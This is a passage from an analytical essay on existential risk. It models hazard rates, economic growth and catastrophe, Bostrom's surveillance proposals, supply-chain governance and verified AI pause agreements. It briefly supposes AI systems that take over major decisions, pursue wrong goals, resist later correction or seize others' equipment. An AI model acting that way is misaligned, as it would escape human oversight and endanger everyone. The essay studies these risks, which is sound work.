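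Fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although North Vietnam had none. Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a taboo against using them, which would be a norm of the kind Szekely and colleagues studied. Nuclear weapons have also failed to prevent smaller wars. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 despite Britain's nuclear arsenal, and India and Pakistan fought each other in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Deterrence seems better at limiting wars between nuclear powers than at preventing them.

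The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports both sides of the dispute. Fear of war led Kennedy and Khrushchev to show restraint and make a bargain: the Soviet missiles left Cuba, the United States promised not to invade, and American missiles quietly left Turkey. But Kennedy's military advisers had pressed for an invasion without knowing that Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons to use against one, so the United States could have unknowingly provoked a nuclear attack. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that luck had prevented nuclear war.

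Restraint and luck may both help explain why there has been no nuclear war, because they protect against different dangers. Fear of retaliation discourages leaders from starting a war on purpose, but it does little to prevent one caused by a faulty warning system or a misunderstood order. Deterrence can even make an accidental war more likely. A state that keeps its missiles ready to launch within minutes is harder to disarm by surprise, but it also has only minutes to find out whether a warning is false. Nowak's point about tit-for-tat is especially relevant here, since a mistaken first strike would leave little room for forgiveness.

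The record since 1945 is too short to show how much of the peace is due to deterrence, and survivors cannot easily judge how much of their survival was luck. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from the earlier history of large wars.

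## How the risk adds up over time

A yearly chance of catastrophe that is too small for anyone to notice can become large over a few centuries. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe in a year given that none has happened yet, stays at 0.1%. Over 200 years, those yearly chances add up to 0.2. If H is that total, the probability of surviving the whole period is

exp(−H)

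or 82% in this case.

The hazard rate may change, though. Suppose that growing technological power would raise it at a rate g if nothing else changed, and that better safeguards would lower it at a rate s. After t years, a hazard that starts at h becomes

h × exp((g − s)t)

The table shows three cases in which the hazard starts at 0.1% a year.

| | H after 200 years | Chance of surviving 200 years | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
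|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard shrinks by 1% a year | 0.09 | 92% | 90% |
| Hazard stays constant | 0.20 | 82% | 0 |
| Hazard grows by 1% a year | 0.64 | 53% | 0 |

If s is greater than g, H never exceeds h/(s − g). Otherwise H grows without limit, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Even a finite H can mean a large risk of catastrophe. If s exceeded g by only 0.1 percentage points, H would approach 1, and the chance of surviving indefinitely would be 37%.

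The scaling claim implies that g is positive. The intensification claim implies that technology also reduces s, because competitors abandon safeguards. The pacing problem is more serious than it first seemed. In the bay, the fleet had four times the capacity its rules suited, because the rules were always twenty years out of date. If the hazard depends on that ratio, a constant delay means a constant hazard, which eventually ends in catastrophe. Institutions therefore have to keep gaining on technology, not just stop losing ground.

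### State risk and step risk

Whether slowing technology down helps depends on where the risk comes from. Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. For example, every year with nuclear arsenals brings another chance of war. Step risk comes from moving to the next level, however long the move takes. Teller raised a step risk when he wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

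Suppose people will introduce ten new technologies, and each introduction adds 0.01 to H. Existing weapons add another 0.001 a year until the tenth technology arrives and makes the world safe.

| Pace | State risk | Step risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One technology every 5 years | 0.05 | 0.10 | 86% |
| One every 10 years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 82% |
| One every 20 years | 0.20 | 0.10 | 74% |

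Going faster helps in this example because people spend less time exposed to the existing weapons. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. If developers take longer to reach a given level of capability, state risk has more time to build up, but the step risk of getting there is no smaller.

Stopping is different from slowing down. If people introduced one technology a decade and stopped for good after the fifth, they would avoid half the step risk. Until year 150, they would be safer than if they had carried on. After that, the extra state risk would outweigh the step risk they had avoided. By year 1,000, their chance of having survived would be 35%, against 82% if they had carried on. The choice therefore depends on how far ahead people look and on whether the tenth technology makes the world safe.

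### The case for faster growth

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster economic growth can lower total risk. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and point out that much of the earlier work assumes that stagnation is perfectly safe. Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of the paper in 2019.

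Trammell and Aschenbrenner (December 2024 version) begin with pure state risk, where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative hazard, H, is then the sum of each level's hazard rate multiplied by the years people spend there. If they move through every level twice as fast, H halves. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain at either speed. Faster progress therefore either lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged, even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one.

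Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a return to the world of 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again. If the century were repeated enough times, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

This argument requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Suppose power raises the hazard by 1% a year, safeguards lower it by 2%, and people have a 92% chance of surviving 200 years. If both rates double, the chance rises to 95%. But if power raises the hazard by 3% a year while safeguards still lower it by 2%, the chance falls to 53%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a similar example, in which safety improves on a fixed schedule and faster technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. A fixed schedule for safety is an extreme form of the pacing problem, so their result gives little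 reassurance to anyone who thinks institutions can't be sped up.

The model therefore includes a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection. In the simulation, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, but halving the fraction of potential output that people consume cuts the hazard to a quarter. If technology doubles and people consume no more than before, that fraction halves, so the hazard is half what it was.

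Richer people are more willing to make this trade because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a number, γ, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the planner eventually cuts the hazard fast enough to keep H finite. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even under the planner's best policy. They set γ to 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

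The hazard then follows an "existential risk Kuznets curve", rising and later falling as people grow richer, a pattern economists have also described for pollution. The simulation starts in 1949 and puts today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. In the simulation, the hazard peaks around 2049, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely from now on. A sudden leap forward of ten years would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

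The planner also has to make enormous sacrifices. Total consumption keeps growing, but in the long run the fraction of potential output that people consume falls by 1.2% a year, halving about every 58 years. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the world's true sacrifice is much larger, because Ord's figure leaves out both the cost of regulation and any spending that also reduces smaller dangers.

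### Where faster growth could backfire

Real governments compete with each other rather than acting as a single planner. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter called Carl objected that people, however rich, can spend on war and dangerous technology out of fear of being conquered. This is a serious problem for the Kuznets curve if the intensification claim is right. Growth makes people more willing to spend on safety, but it may also make those who do so fall further behind their rivals.

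*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft by Currie (2026), is a little more hopeful. In one of its models, competitors eventually stop racing if the race makes them rich enough, though the outcome is often worse than the one a planner would choose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

Step risk, which they call transition risk, can reverse it too. Suppose running experiments twice as fast multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. The experiments take half as long, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 1.5, perhaps because people have less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, the total risk rises by 41%.

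Once people are making sacrifices for safety, faster technological progress leads them to make larger ones. With the values in the simulation, a brief acceleration then lowers risk unless ζ is above 5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that this depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases. Safety equipment, by contrast, must be bought for each laboratory.

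2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay on a business blog, quotes a passage from the latest version of the paper. According to the passage, faster growth can lower state risk while raising step risk, so the safest growth rate may be finite, but it remains positive as long as there is any state risk. This doesn't support 2PM's conclusion that people should outrun risk and that slowing down usually makes things worse, because a safest growth rate of 0.5% a year would be positive and still far below the present rate.

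How high the risk peaks also matters. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggested that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and much higher ahead. Suppose today's hazard is 0.01% a year and getting through the dangerous period would add 1 to H. Stagnating for a thousand years would leave a 90% chance of survival, compared with 37% for going through the dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result concerns survival with no time limit, so someone who cares mainly about the next thousand years could reasonably prefer stagnation.

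The effects of stopping a technology are hard to predict. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues that society keeps changing when a technology is frozen, and gives the example of delays to nuclear power, which led people to burn more coal. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that regulation of nuclear power probably slowed American growth, yet the following 45 years were hardly catastrophic. Both can be true, because burning more coal can do a great deal of damage without threatening civilization. The nuclear case is weak evidence about halting technology in general, because other industries kept innovating.

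### Thorstad and the time of perils

Many people who care about the distant future believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which existential risk is high now but will soon fall permanently. The astronomer Carl Sagan famously described the idea, and the philosopher David Thorstad has examined how much depends on it.

If the risk of extinction is one in six in every century, humanity will complete five more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that average only to six. But if the risk is one in six this century and one in 10,000 in each century after it, the average is about 8,300 centuries, and removing this century's risk would add about 1,700 more. The argument that reducing today's risk has astronomical value therefore requires the risk to be high now and very low later.

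Thorstad complains that people have mostly asserted that risk will later fall, without defending the claim. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for it. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version makes risk depend on consumption, when technological growth plausibly drives the most worrying risks. If advances in biology make engineered viruses more dangerous, consuming less doesn't necessarily make people safer.

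Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model avoids this criticism because its hazard rises directly with technology. But the model only partly avoids it, because it still assumes that people can reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. They say that without this assumption, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which would also destroy civilization.

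Thorstad asks for a reason to expect a permanent fall in risk. That is hard to give for anyone who thinks institutions are steadily falling behind technology and still hopes for a very long future, because something would have to reverse the trend. His criticism doesn't imply that the danger is small or that it will last forever.

### How much risk growth is worth

People might accept some danger for the sake of the benefits of growth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do all economically valuable work. They split the chance of doom into four probabilities: that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over major decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that its goals are right at first but nobody can correct them later (p₄). The chance of doom is

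p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

or 19% if each probability is one half. Growiec and Prettner say that no experts have estimated the four components, so they ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept.

In one calculation, successful AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, while misaligned AI kills everyone immediately. The planner's choice depends on γ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of extinction. (The paper's text gives 0.0028%, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) With γ at 1, extra consumption loses value more slowly, and the planner accepts up to 45%.

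The low figure also depends heavily on how much people value being alive relative to consuming more. Growiec and Prettner's numbers imply that a year of life is worth about 430 times what a person consumes in a year, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume about 4 times. Using the smaller value in Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 21%. Their result therefore doesn't set a precise limit on acceptable risk, though even 21% is well below the risk that the most pessimistic researchers expect.

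Growiec and Prettner also model a hazard that increases as consumption grows, under an AI that never spends anything to reduce it. In the simplest version, humanity's expected remaining lifetime is √(π/(2εg)) years, where g is now the growth rate of the economy and ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard. If ε is 0.001, that lifetime is 177 years when the economy grows 5% a year and 72 years when it grows 30%. Faster growth shortens it because the AI spends nothing on safety, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner spends more and more.

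*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) asks whether to pause science if it will soon let many people engineer deadly viruses. A year's pause delays the danger by a year but gives up a year of progress in income and health. Clancy finds that, if extinction is impossible, science is worth continuing unless the new danger kills more than about 0.15% of people a year. Forecasts from a tournament on existential risk imply much lower death rates. Those by superforecasters, who have a good record on short-term questions, imply 0.0021% a year, and those by experts in the relevant fields imply 0.0385%.

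The experts' forecasts imply an extinction risk of 1 in 4,375 a year once the danger begins, and the superforecasters' imply 1 in 625,000. On the experts' figures, a pause is better if the long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is 19,000 to 91,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but neither group has a track record of forecasting extinction.

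Faster science adds risk in Clancy's main model and lowers it in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's because the models differ on what ends the danger. Clancy assumes the dangerous period may end in any year, for instance because of transformative AI, regardless of how fast biology advances. With faster biology, the danger then starts sooner without ending sooner. If science itself supplies the remedy, faster science makes the danger both start and end sooner. If the dangerous knowledge is already public, pausing science can't delay the danger, so Clancy finds science worth continuing however large the danger is.

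Extra time helps only if people use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* starts from the same scenario as Gan's model of racing companies, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe. To keep the hazard near 1% a month, safety research would have to make the final model 57 times safer, which means halving the hazard about 5.8 times. At the rate Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, so the full reduction would take about 17 months. If competition from a rival allows a delay of at most a year, the company has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no company could meet both the hazard limit and the deadline.

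A company can also become safer without slowing down. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. Customers receive 11.5% less service during development, and AI advances as fast as before. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another, and H falls by nearly half in both. This raises s without changing g, but the size of the effect depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

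### What survival so far shows

Rönn warns that humanity's survival so far does not show that the hazard is low. Judging danger only from survivors is called survivorship bias, and Rönn illustrates it with a story from the Second World War. The Allies noticed that bombers came back with most of the damage in their wings and tails, and planned to put armour there. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to protect the undamaged places, because planes hit there had not returned.

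Rönn's Fragility of Life Hypothesis holds that life inherently carries the seeds of its own destruction. If so, its long history on Earth may be mostly luck. He imagines ten billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem, and a gene for reckless consumption that eventually leaves a room lifeless. After 126 generations, one room still has life in it. The numbers fit if each room has a one-in-six chance of ruin in every generation, since

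10,000,000,000 × (5/6)^126 ≈ 1

The inhabitants of the last room would look back on 126 peaceful generations and conclude that life was stable.

People disagree about whether the survivors would be wrong to take their survival as evidence that the rooms are safe. Suppose they are unsure whether rooms are fragile, as Rönn describes, or perfectly safe. If their evidence is only that at least one room survived, it barely favours safety, because there was a 65% chance of that even with fragile rooms. But the survival of their own room, if that counts as the evidence, favours safety by about ten billion to one.

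A well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie supports the more reassuring reading. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. A defender of Rönn could answer that if ten billion prisoners faced firing squads, some might survive by luck and would reason the same way.

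Bostrom, Ćirković and the researcher Anders Sandberg have argued that the historical record makes catastrophes that would have prevented our existence look rarer than they are, a bias they call the "anthropic shadow". The philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued that there is no such bias. Rönn doubts that anyone can know how fragile life is without finding life on other planets, though he thinks detailed simulations of evolution could help.

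The dispute makes little difference to estimates of the danger from modern technology, because the record is short. Humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945 if the hazard were 0.1% a year, and a 44% chance if it were 1%. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, it favours the lower figure by only about two to one. It does count strongly against a hazard of 5% a year, which would have left a 2% chance of surviving that long.

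Natural dangers have a much longer record. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural risk of human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, which is consistent with how long other mammal species usually last. But asteroids and volcanoes don't become more dangerous as people invent things, so this estimate can't be used to judge the risk from weapons or AI.

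#### Mass extinctions

Rönn looks for near-disasters in the fossil record because a total disaster could leave no one to find the evidence. Drawing on the palaeontologist Peter Ward, he lists six episodes in which living things may have made the planet hostile to other life. They include the rise of oxygen and ice ages that algae or early land plants may have helped cause by removing carbon dioxide from the air. About 252 million years ago, methane-producing microbes may have warmed the climate during the worst extinction on record.

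These explanations are hypotheses, as Rönn acknowledges in his table. In two of the six cases, he proposes that the harmful bacteria multiplied after volcanic eruptions, so life may only have made a geological disaster worse. Like the cyanobacteria, the other organisms he blames generally survived, so these aren't cases of evolutionary suicide. The asteroid impact that killed most of the dinosaurs had nothing to do with selection.

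Life also recovered every time. Rönn sees this as one of the strongest arguments against his hypothesis, since models of competing species suggest that populations stabilize again as long as something survives. This is much less encouraging for humanity than for life in general, because a recovery that takes millions of years could easily happen without humans.

#### The silence of other planets

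Rönn also argues from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers see no sign of other civilizations even though the galaxy has billions of stars. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong have argued that a civilization could spread across a galaxy within a few million years. Rönn infers that natural selection may stop complex life almost everywhere before it gets that far. In support, he cites Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and Eric Drexler, who estimated how improbable the major evolutionary transitions were and concluded that humans may be alone in the observable universe.

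But the galaxy would be just as quiet if life hardly ever began, or if complex cells required an extraordinary accident. Rönn replies that the chemistry that started life on Earth may be common elsewhere. Even so, early cells on other planets might never have become complex. The silence would then be no evidence that civilizations destroy themselves. It would even be mildly reassuring, because humanity would already have passed the hardest steps.

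#### Nuclear near-misses

The evidence closest to the present danger comes from nuclear weapons. Rönn points to a history of mistakes, technical failures and miscommunication, including lost weapons and accidental detonations. Those detonations involved only conventional explosives, but other incidents came closer to disaster. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A later government review concluded that a single switch had kept one of them from exploding. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

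Such incidents can suggest either that the world was lucky or that its safeguards worked. The switch in North Carolina prevented an explosion, as it was meant to. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning if he had passed it on. Estimating a hazard rate from near-misses therefore requires knowing the chance that each would have led to war. Suppose there have been ten. If each had a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war was about 90%. If each had a 10% chance, it was about 35%, and if each had a 50% chance, it was about 0.1%.

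The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against the most alarming reading of the near-misses, though it can't show whether each carried a risk of 1% or 10%. Rönn suggests that confidence drawn from this record may be another case of survivorship bias. That objection would hold if a nuclear war left nobody alive, but the projection he cites has one killing 5 billion people, which would leave about 3 billion to remember it.

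## Proposals for closing the gap

The village could have saved its bay in several ways, each with a counterpart among the proposals for reducing existential risk. It could have put an inspector on every trawler, persuaded fish merchants to refuse an overfisher's catch, or built a hatchery to restock the bay. It could also have agreed with the next village to keep both fleets in port, or let a harbour master change the quota overnight. Reducing existential risk is harder, because even a small constant hazard eventually ends in catastrophe, so the measures have to keep working as technology advances.

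### Policing and world government

Bostrom considers four general ways to make the world safe from a very dangerous invention: steer which technologies people develop, change people's motives, police individuals far more thoroughly, or strengthen global governance. He thinks only the last two, used together, would protect against most such inventions. These two measures would close the gap by giving institutions powers that no institution has had before.

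Bostrom expects little from changing motives. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take. Suppose the number needed could lie anywhere across four powers of ten. Halving the group prevents disaster only if that number falls between the group's new size and its old one. A factor of two covers just 0.3 of a power of ten, or 7.5% of the range. The earlier formula for many capable people showed a larger benefit, since halving p nearly halved a small risk. But that formula applies when attempts are rare, while Bostrom's estimate assumes that many people already have both the means and the motive.

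To show what thorough policing might involve, Nick Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. AI software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The officer can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and programs monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP in total.

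Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If 8,000 made an attempt and a prevention system stopped 99.9% of them, eight would succeed. Civilization could survive that if each destroyed a city, but not if each could destroy the world. If the system also wrongly accused one innocent person in 10,000, it would accuse 800,000 people, or 100 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would support imprisoning people at that ratio after a few great cities had been destroyed.

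The public would be unlikely to support a mass surveillance system before a dangerous technology was discovered. Building the system would then take years, but a blogger could spread instructions for using the technology in hours. Bostrom therefore discusses building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off, but he admits that this could make oppression more likely, since whoever next took power would inherit it.

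Domestic surveillance also doesn't stop states from attacking each other. It may make wars worse, because the bloodiest ones depended on governments good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens. Bostrom looks to a global authority to prevent wars between states. It could order states to dismantle a weapon, send in inspectors and perhaps keep its own arsenal. It would also have to impose surveillance on any country that rejected it on privacy grounds. The historical record is discouraging, because both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

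Critics charge that this plan risks permanent worldwide tyranny, which is by definition also an existential catastrophe. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year and the system removes nine-tenths of it. The world is still worse off if the system adds more than 0.09% a year to the chance of permanent tyranny. Nobody can estimate that chance well, but it may be high, because past dictatorships have fallen to foreign armies or revolts, whereas a world government would have no foreign enemies and could watch every revolt being planned. Bostrom concedes that such a government might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh this risk.

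He also suggests narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers wouldn't need their own machines. These measures protect against fewer dangers, but they require watching thousands of people instead of billions.

### Supply chains and reputation

Rönn shares the fear of tyranny and looks for a way to restrain competitors without a central ruler. He points out that nobody can make an advanced product alone. He calls a supplier, investor or skilled worker a "governance node" if their refusal to cooperate can stop a dangerous project. Uranium suppliers are nodes for nuclear weapons, and the few companies that make advanced chips are nodes for AI. The proposal addresses the argument's first premise, that competition favours short-sighted behaviour, by making such behaviour unprofitable.

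To decide whom the nodes should refuse, he proposes a "reputational market". Participants say in surveys what they value and how to measure it. Traders then bet on how much a company will affect those measures, and the market combines their forecasts into a score. In his example, traders expect an oil company to emit 0.3 million tonnes of greenhouse gases and to cost people 1,053 years of healthy life. If a million tonnes has a weight of 5% and a thousand years has a weight of 10%, the score is

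0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.10 = 0.1203

where a higher number means more harm.

The score matters because a company with a bad reputation damages the reputations of those that do business with it. Rönn imagines that traders think "Irresponsible AI Inc." is likely to enable a terrorist attack. If the chipmaker TSMC keeps supplying the company, TSMC's own reputation suffers, and the Dutch company ASML may stop selling TSMC the machines that print chips. ASML has a reason to stop because it wants money from pension funds, which protect their own reputations. The AI company then has to change its practices or lose its supply of chips.

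This is indirect reciprocity with companies in place of individuals, and it works only if every threat in the chain is believable. If the AI company's business is worth 2 to TSMC and ASML's machines are worth 100, TSMC should refuse to supply the AI company once the chance of losing the machines exceeds 2%. But TSMC is one of ASML's largest customers. If its business is worth 30 to ASML and the pension funds' goodwill is worth 10, ASML will keep selling to TSMC even if the funds object. TSMC can predict this, so it has no reason to refuse the AI company.

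Pension funds in rich countries manage $51 trillion, which Rönn considers enough to get everyone else to act. They have less influence over ASML than that sum suggests, because ASML pays for most of its research out of sales, and a fund that sells its ASML shares has to sell them to another investor, who may not share its objections. As evidence that investors can change behaviour, Rönn cites his own company's network, whose clients have invited an average of 19 suppliers each to manage their carbon emissions. An invitation doesn't show that a supplier cut its emissions, and he gives no figure for how far emissions fell.

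Investors have already tried scoring companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. Rönn reports that different agencies' ESG ratings have an average correlation of only 54%, compared with 94–96% for credit ratings. One agency gave greenhouse gases 24 times as much weight as another. Companies can also raise their scores by publishing plans and promises. The electric car maker Tesla scored lower than the oil company Shell.

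Rönn argues that a reputational market would do better because traders would profit only by predicting real outcomes. That is plausible for workplace deaths or emissions, which people can count every year. Credit agencies presumably agree so closely because they all predict the same thing, whether a borrower will repay, and can check thousands of past cases. Nobody has such a record for catastrophes, and a trader who expects human extinction has no reason to bet on it, because they could not collect if they were right. The scores would therefore be least reliable for existential risk.

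A score based on what people say is important to them might also give little weight to the dangers Rönn most wants to prevent. In a survey he cites, 37% of people rated personal agency as very important, but only 19% said the same of reducing global suffering.

He expects companies to try to game the scores, so he would measure each value in several ways and reward companies for disclosing what traders most want to know. But a company could bet on itself to keep its score high. If a good score protected chip supplies worth $10 billion, losing $50 million on those bets would be cheap. Rivals could also vote for disclosures that revealed the company's trade secrets.

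Governments that lose access to a node can build their own. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, exporting countries restricted sales of nuclear equipment. Pakistan still built a bomb, with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei sold a phone with an advanced chip made in China, although the Dutch government had never let ASML sell its best machines there. The chip was about five years behind TSMC's best. In both cases the restrictions delayed the excluded country but also gave it a strong reason to do without foreign suppliers. Rönn hopes that mutual dependence will instead lead the United States and China to negotiate, and perhaps to develop advanced AI together.

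### Defence before offence

A danger does less harm if the protection against it arrives first. Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This policy addresses the scaling claim because it reduces the harm a reckless act can do, even if people remain just as reckless.

If a weapon arrives in 2040 and adds a hazard of 2% a year until a defence arrives in 2060, the total hazard is 0.4 and humanity has a 67% chance of surviving those twenty years. Delaying the weapon by five years and bringing the defence forward by five shrinks the gap to ten years and raises the chance of survival to 82%. Such a policy can therefore help even if both inventions are inevitable.

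*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) compares its proposed strategy with promoting low-emission energy to limit climate change. Some protective technologies, such as solar panels, replace a dangerous technology by providing the same benefit with less risk. Others make the dangerous technology safer, such as a gene that keeps a modified microbe from surviving outside the laboratory. A third kind, such as vaccines, defends against the harm without changing the technology itself.

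The idea is old. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack. They hoped to make aggressive war impractical, but one state, Qin, eventually conquered all the others.

In *d/acc*, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2025) adds the political condition that the defences must not concentrate power. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He thinks central control is dangerous because the centre can itself be the source of the risk, and gives the example of the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 is airborne.

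He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that spreads slowly because most buildings filter their air. Pocket devices detect the virus in a single breath, and about 60% of people put on a mask or stay at home when they should. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose each infected person would have infected 3 others and clean air cuts that to 1.5. If the precautions prevent 70% of the infections that those who follow them would have caused, the number falls to

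1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87

and the outbreak dies out, although 40% of people did nothing.

Such a defence can avoid the multipolar trap. A school that filters its air protects its own pupils first, so it has a reason to buy the filter even if no other school does, unlike the fish farmer, whose filter mostly benefited the other farms. Schools will still buy too few filters because some of the benefit goes to outsiders, so governments would have to subsidize the filters. Buterin also suggests making the owners of computers and laboratory equipment liable if an AI takes over their equipment and does catastrophic harm with it. This would give many companies an incentive to improve their security before a disaster.

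Sorting defensive from offensive technology is difficult, as von Neumann warned. Even a missile shield, which seems purely defensive, can make it safer to attack. In the earlier example of deterrence, a 10% chance of retaliation was enough to prevent an attack. A shield that lowered the chance from 50% to 5% would make the attack worthwhile. For this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their shields.

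Seemingly harmless research can also turn out to be dangerous. Australian scientists trying to control mice by making them infertile accidentally created a lethal form of mousepox, and Nielsen notes that researchers later refined it to kill even vaccinated mice. He and Buterin also disagree about devices that connect brains to computers. Buterin hopes they will help people keep control of AI, while Nielsen warns that they may create new opportunities for misuse.

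Bostrom advises against developing a laser method of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making nuclear bombs cheaper. He recommends better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He also points out that steering research in this way fails if a weapon remains much easier to build than any defence against it.

One criticism Buterin found especially compelling is that if AI reaches human level within three years and far exceeds it three years later, people won't have time to build enough defences. They would also have to slow the dangerous technology down.

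### An agreement to slow down

A country that slows down alone may fall behind, so the usual proposal is to remove the competition by having rivals pause together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a pause on AI could last.

Suppose two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and one is six months ahead. If the follower secretly broke the agreement while the leader kept to it, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. The leader would therefore have twelve months to discover the secret programme and respond.

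The time the follower needs to catch up shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months, even though neither uses it to improve its AI. If the follower starts to cheat after a year, it begins at the same level of capability as before but with four times as much computing power, and it catches up in 8.6 months. After two years, it needs only 5.7 months. Measuring AI capability would therefore be a worse guide to danger than counting missiles is, because the gap in capability stays the same while the time needed to close it shrinks.

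Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, its rival starts racing too and it gets 1. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret programme, and w the number of months they have. The cheater escapes with probability exp(−mw), so complying is at least as good as cheating when

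2.5 ≥ 3.2 × exp(−mw) + 1 × (1 − exp(−mw))

which requires mw to be at least 0.38. Inspectors then have a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. When they have less time, they have to search harder, and Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 × m. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will pay for inspections only if m is no more than 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.9 months.

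| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detections a month needed | Payoff after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a value of 1, so neither country would willingly continue the pause at month 24. Month 18.9 is the last date at which both would. The AI Futures Project has proposed a verified five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

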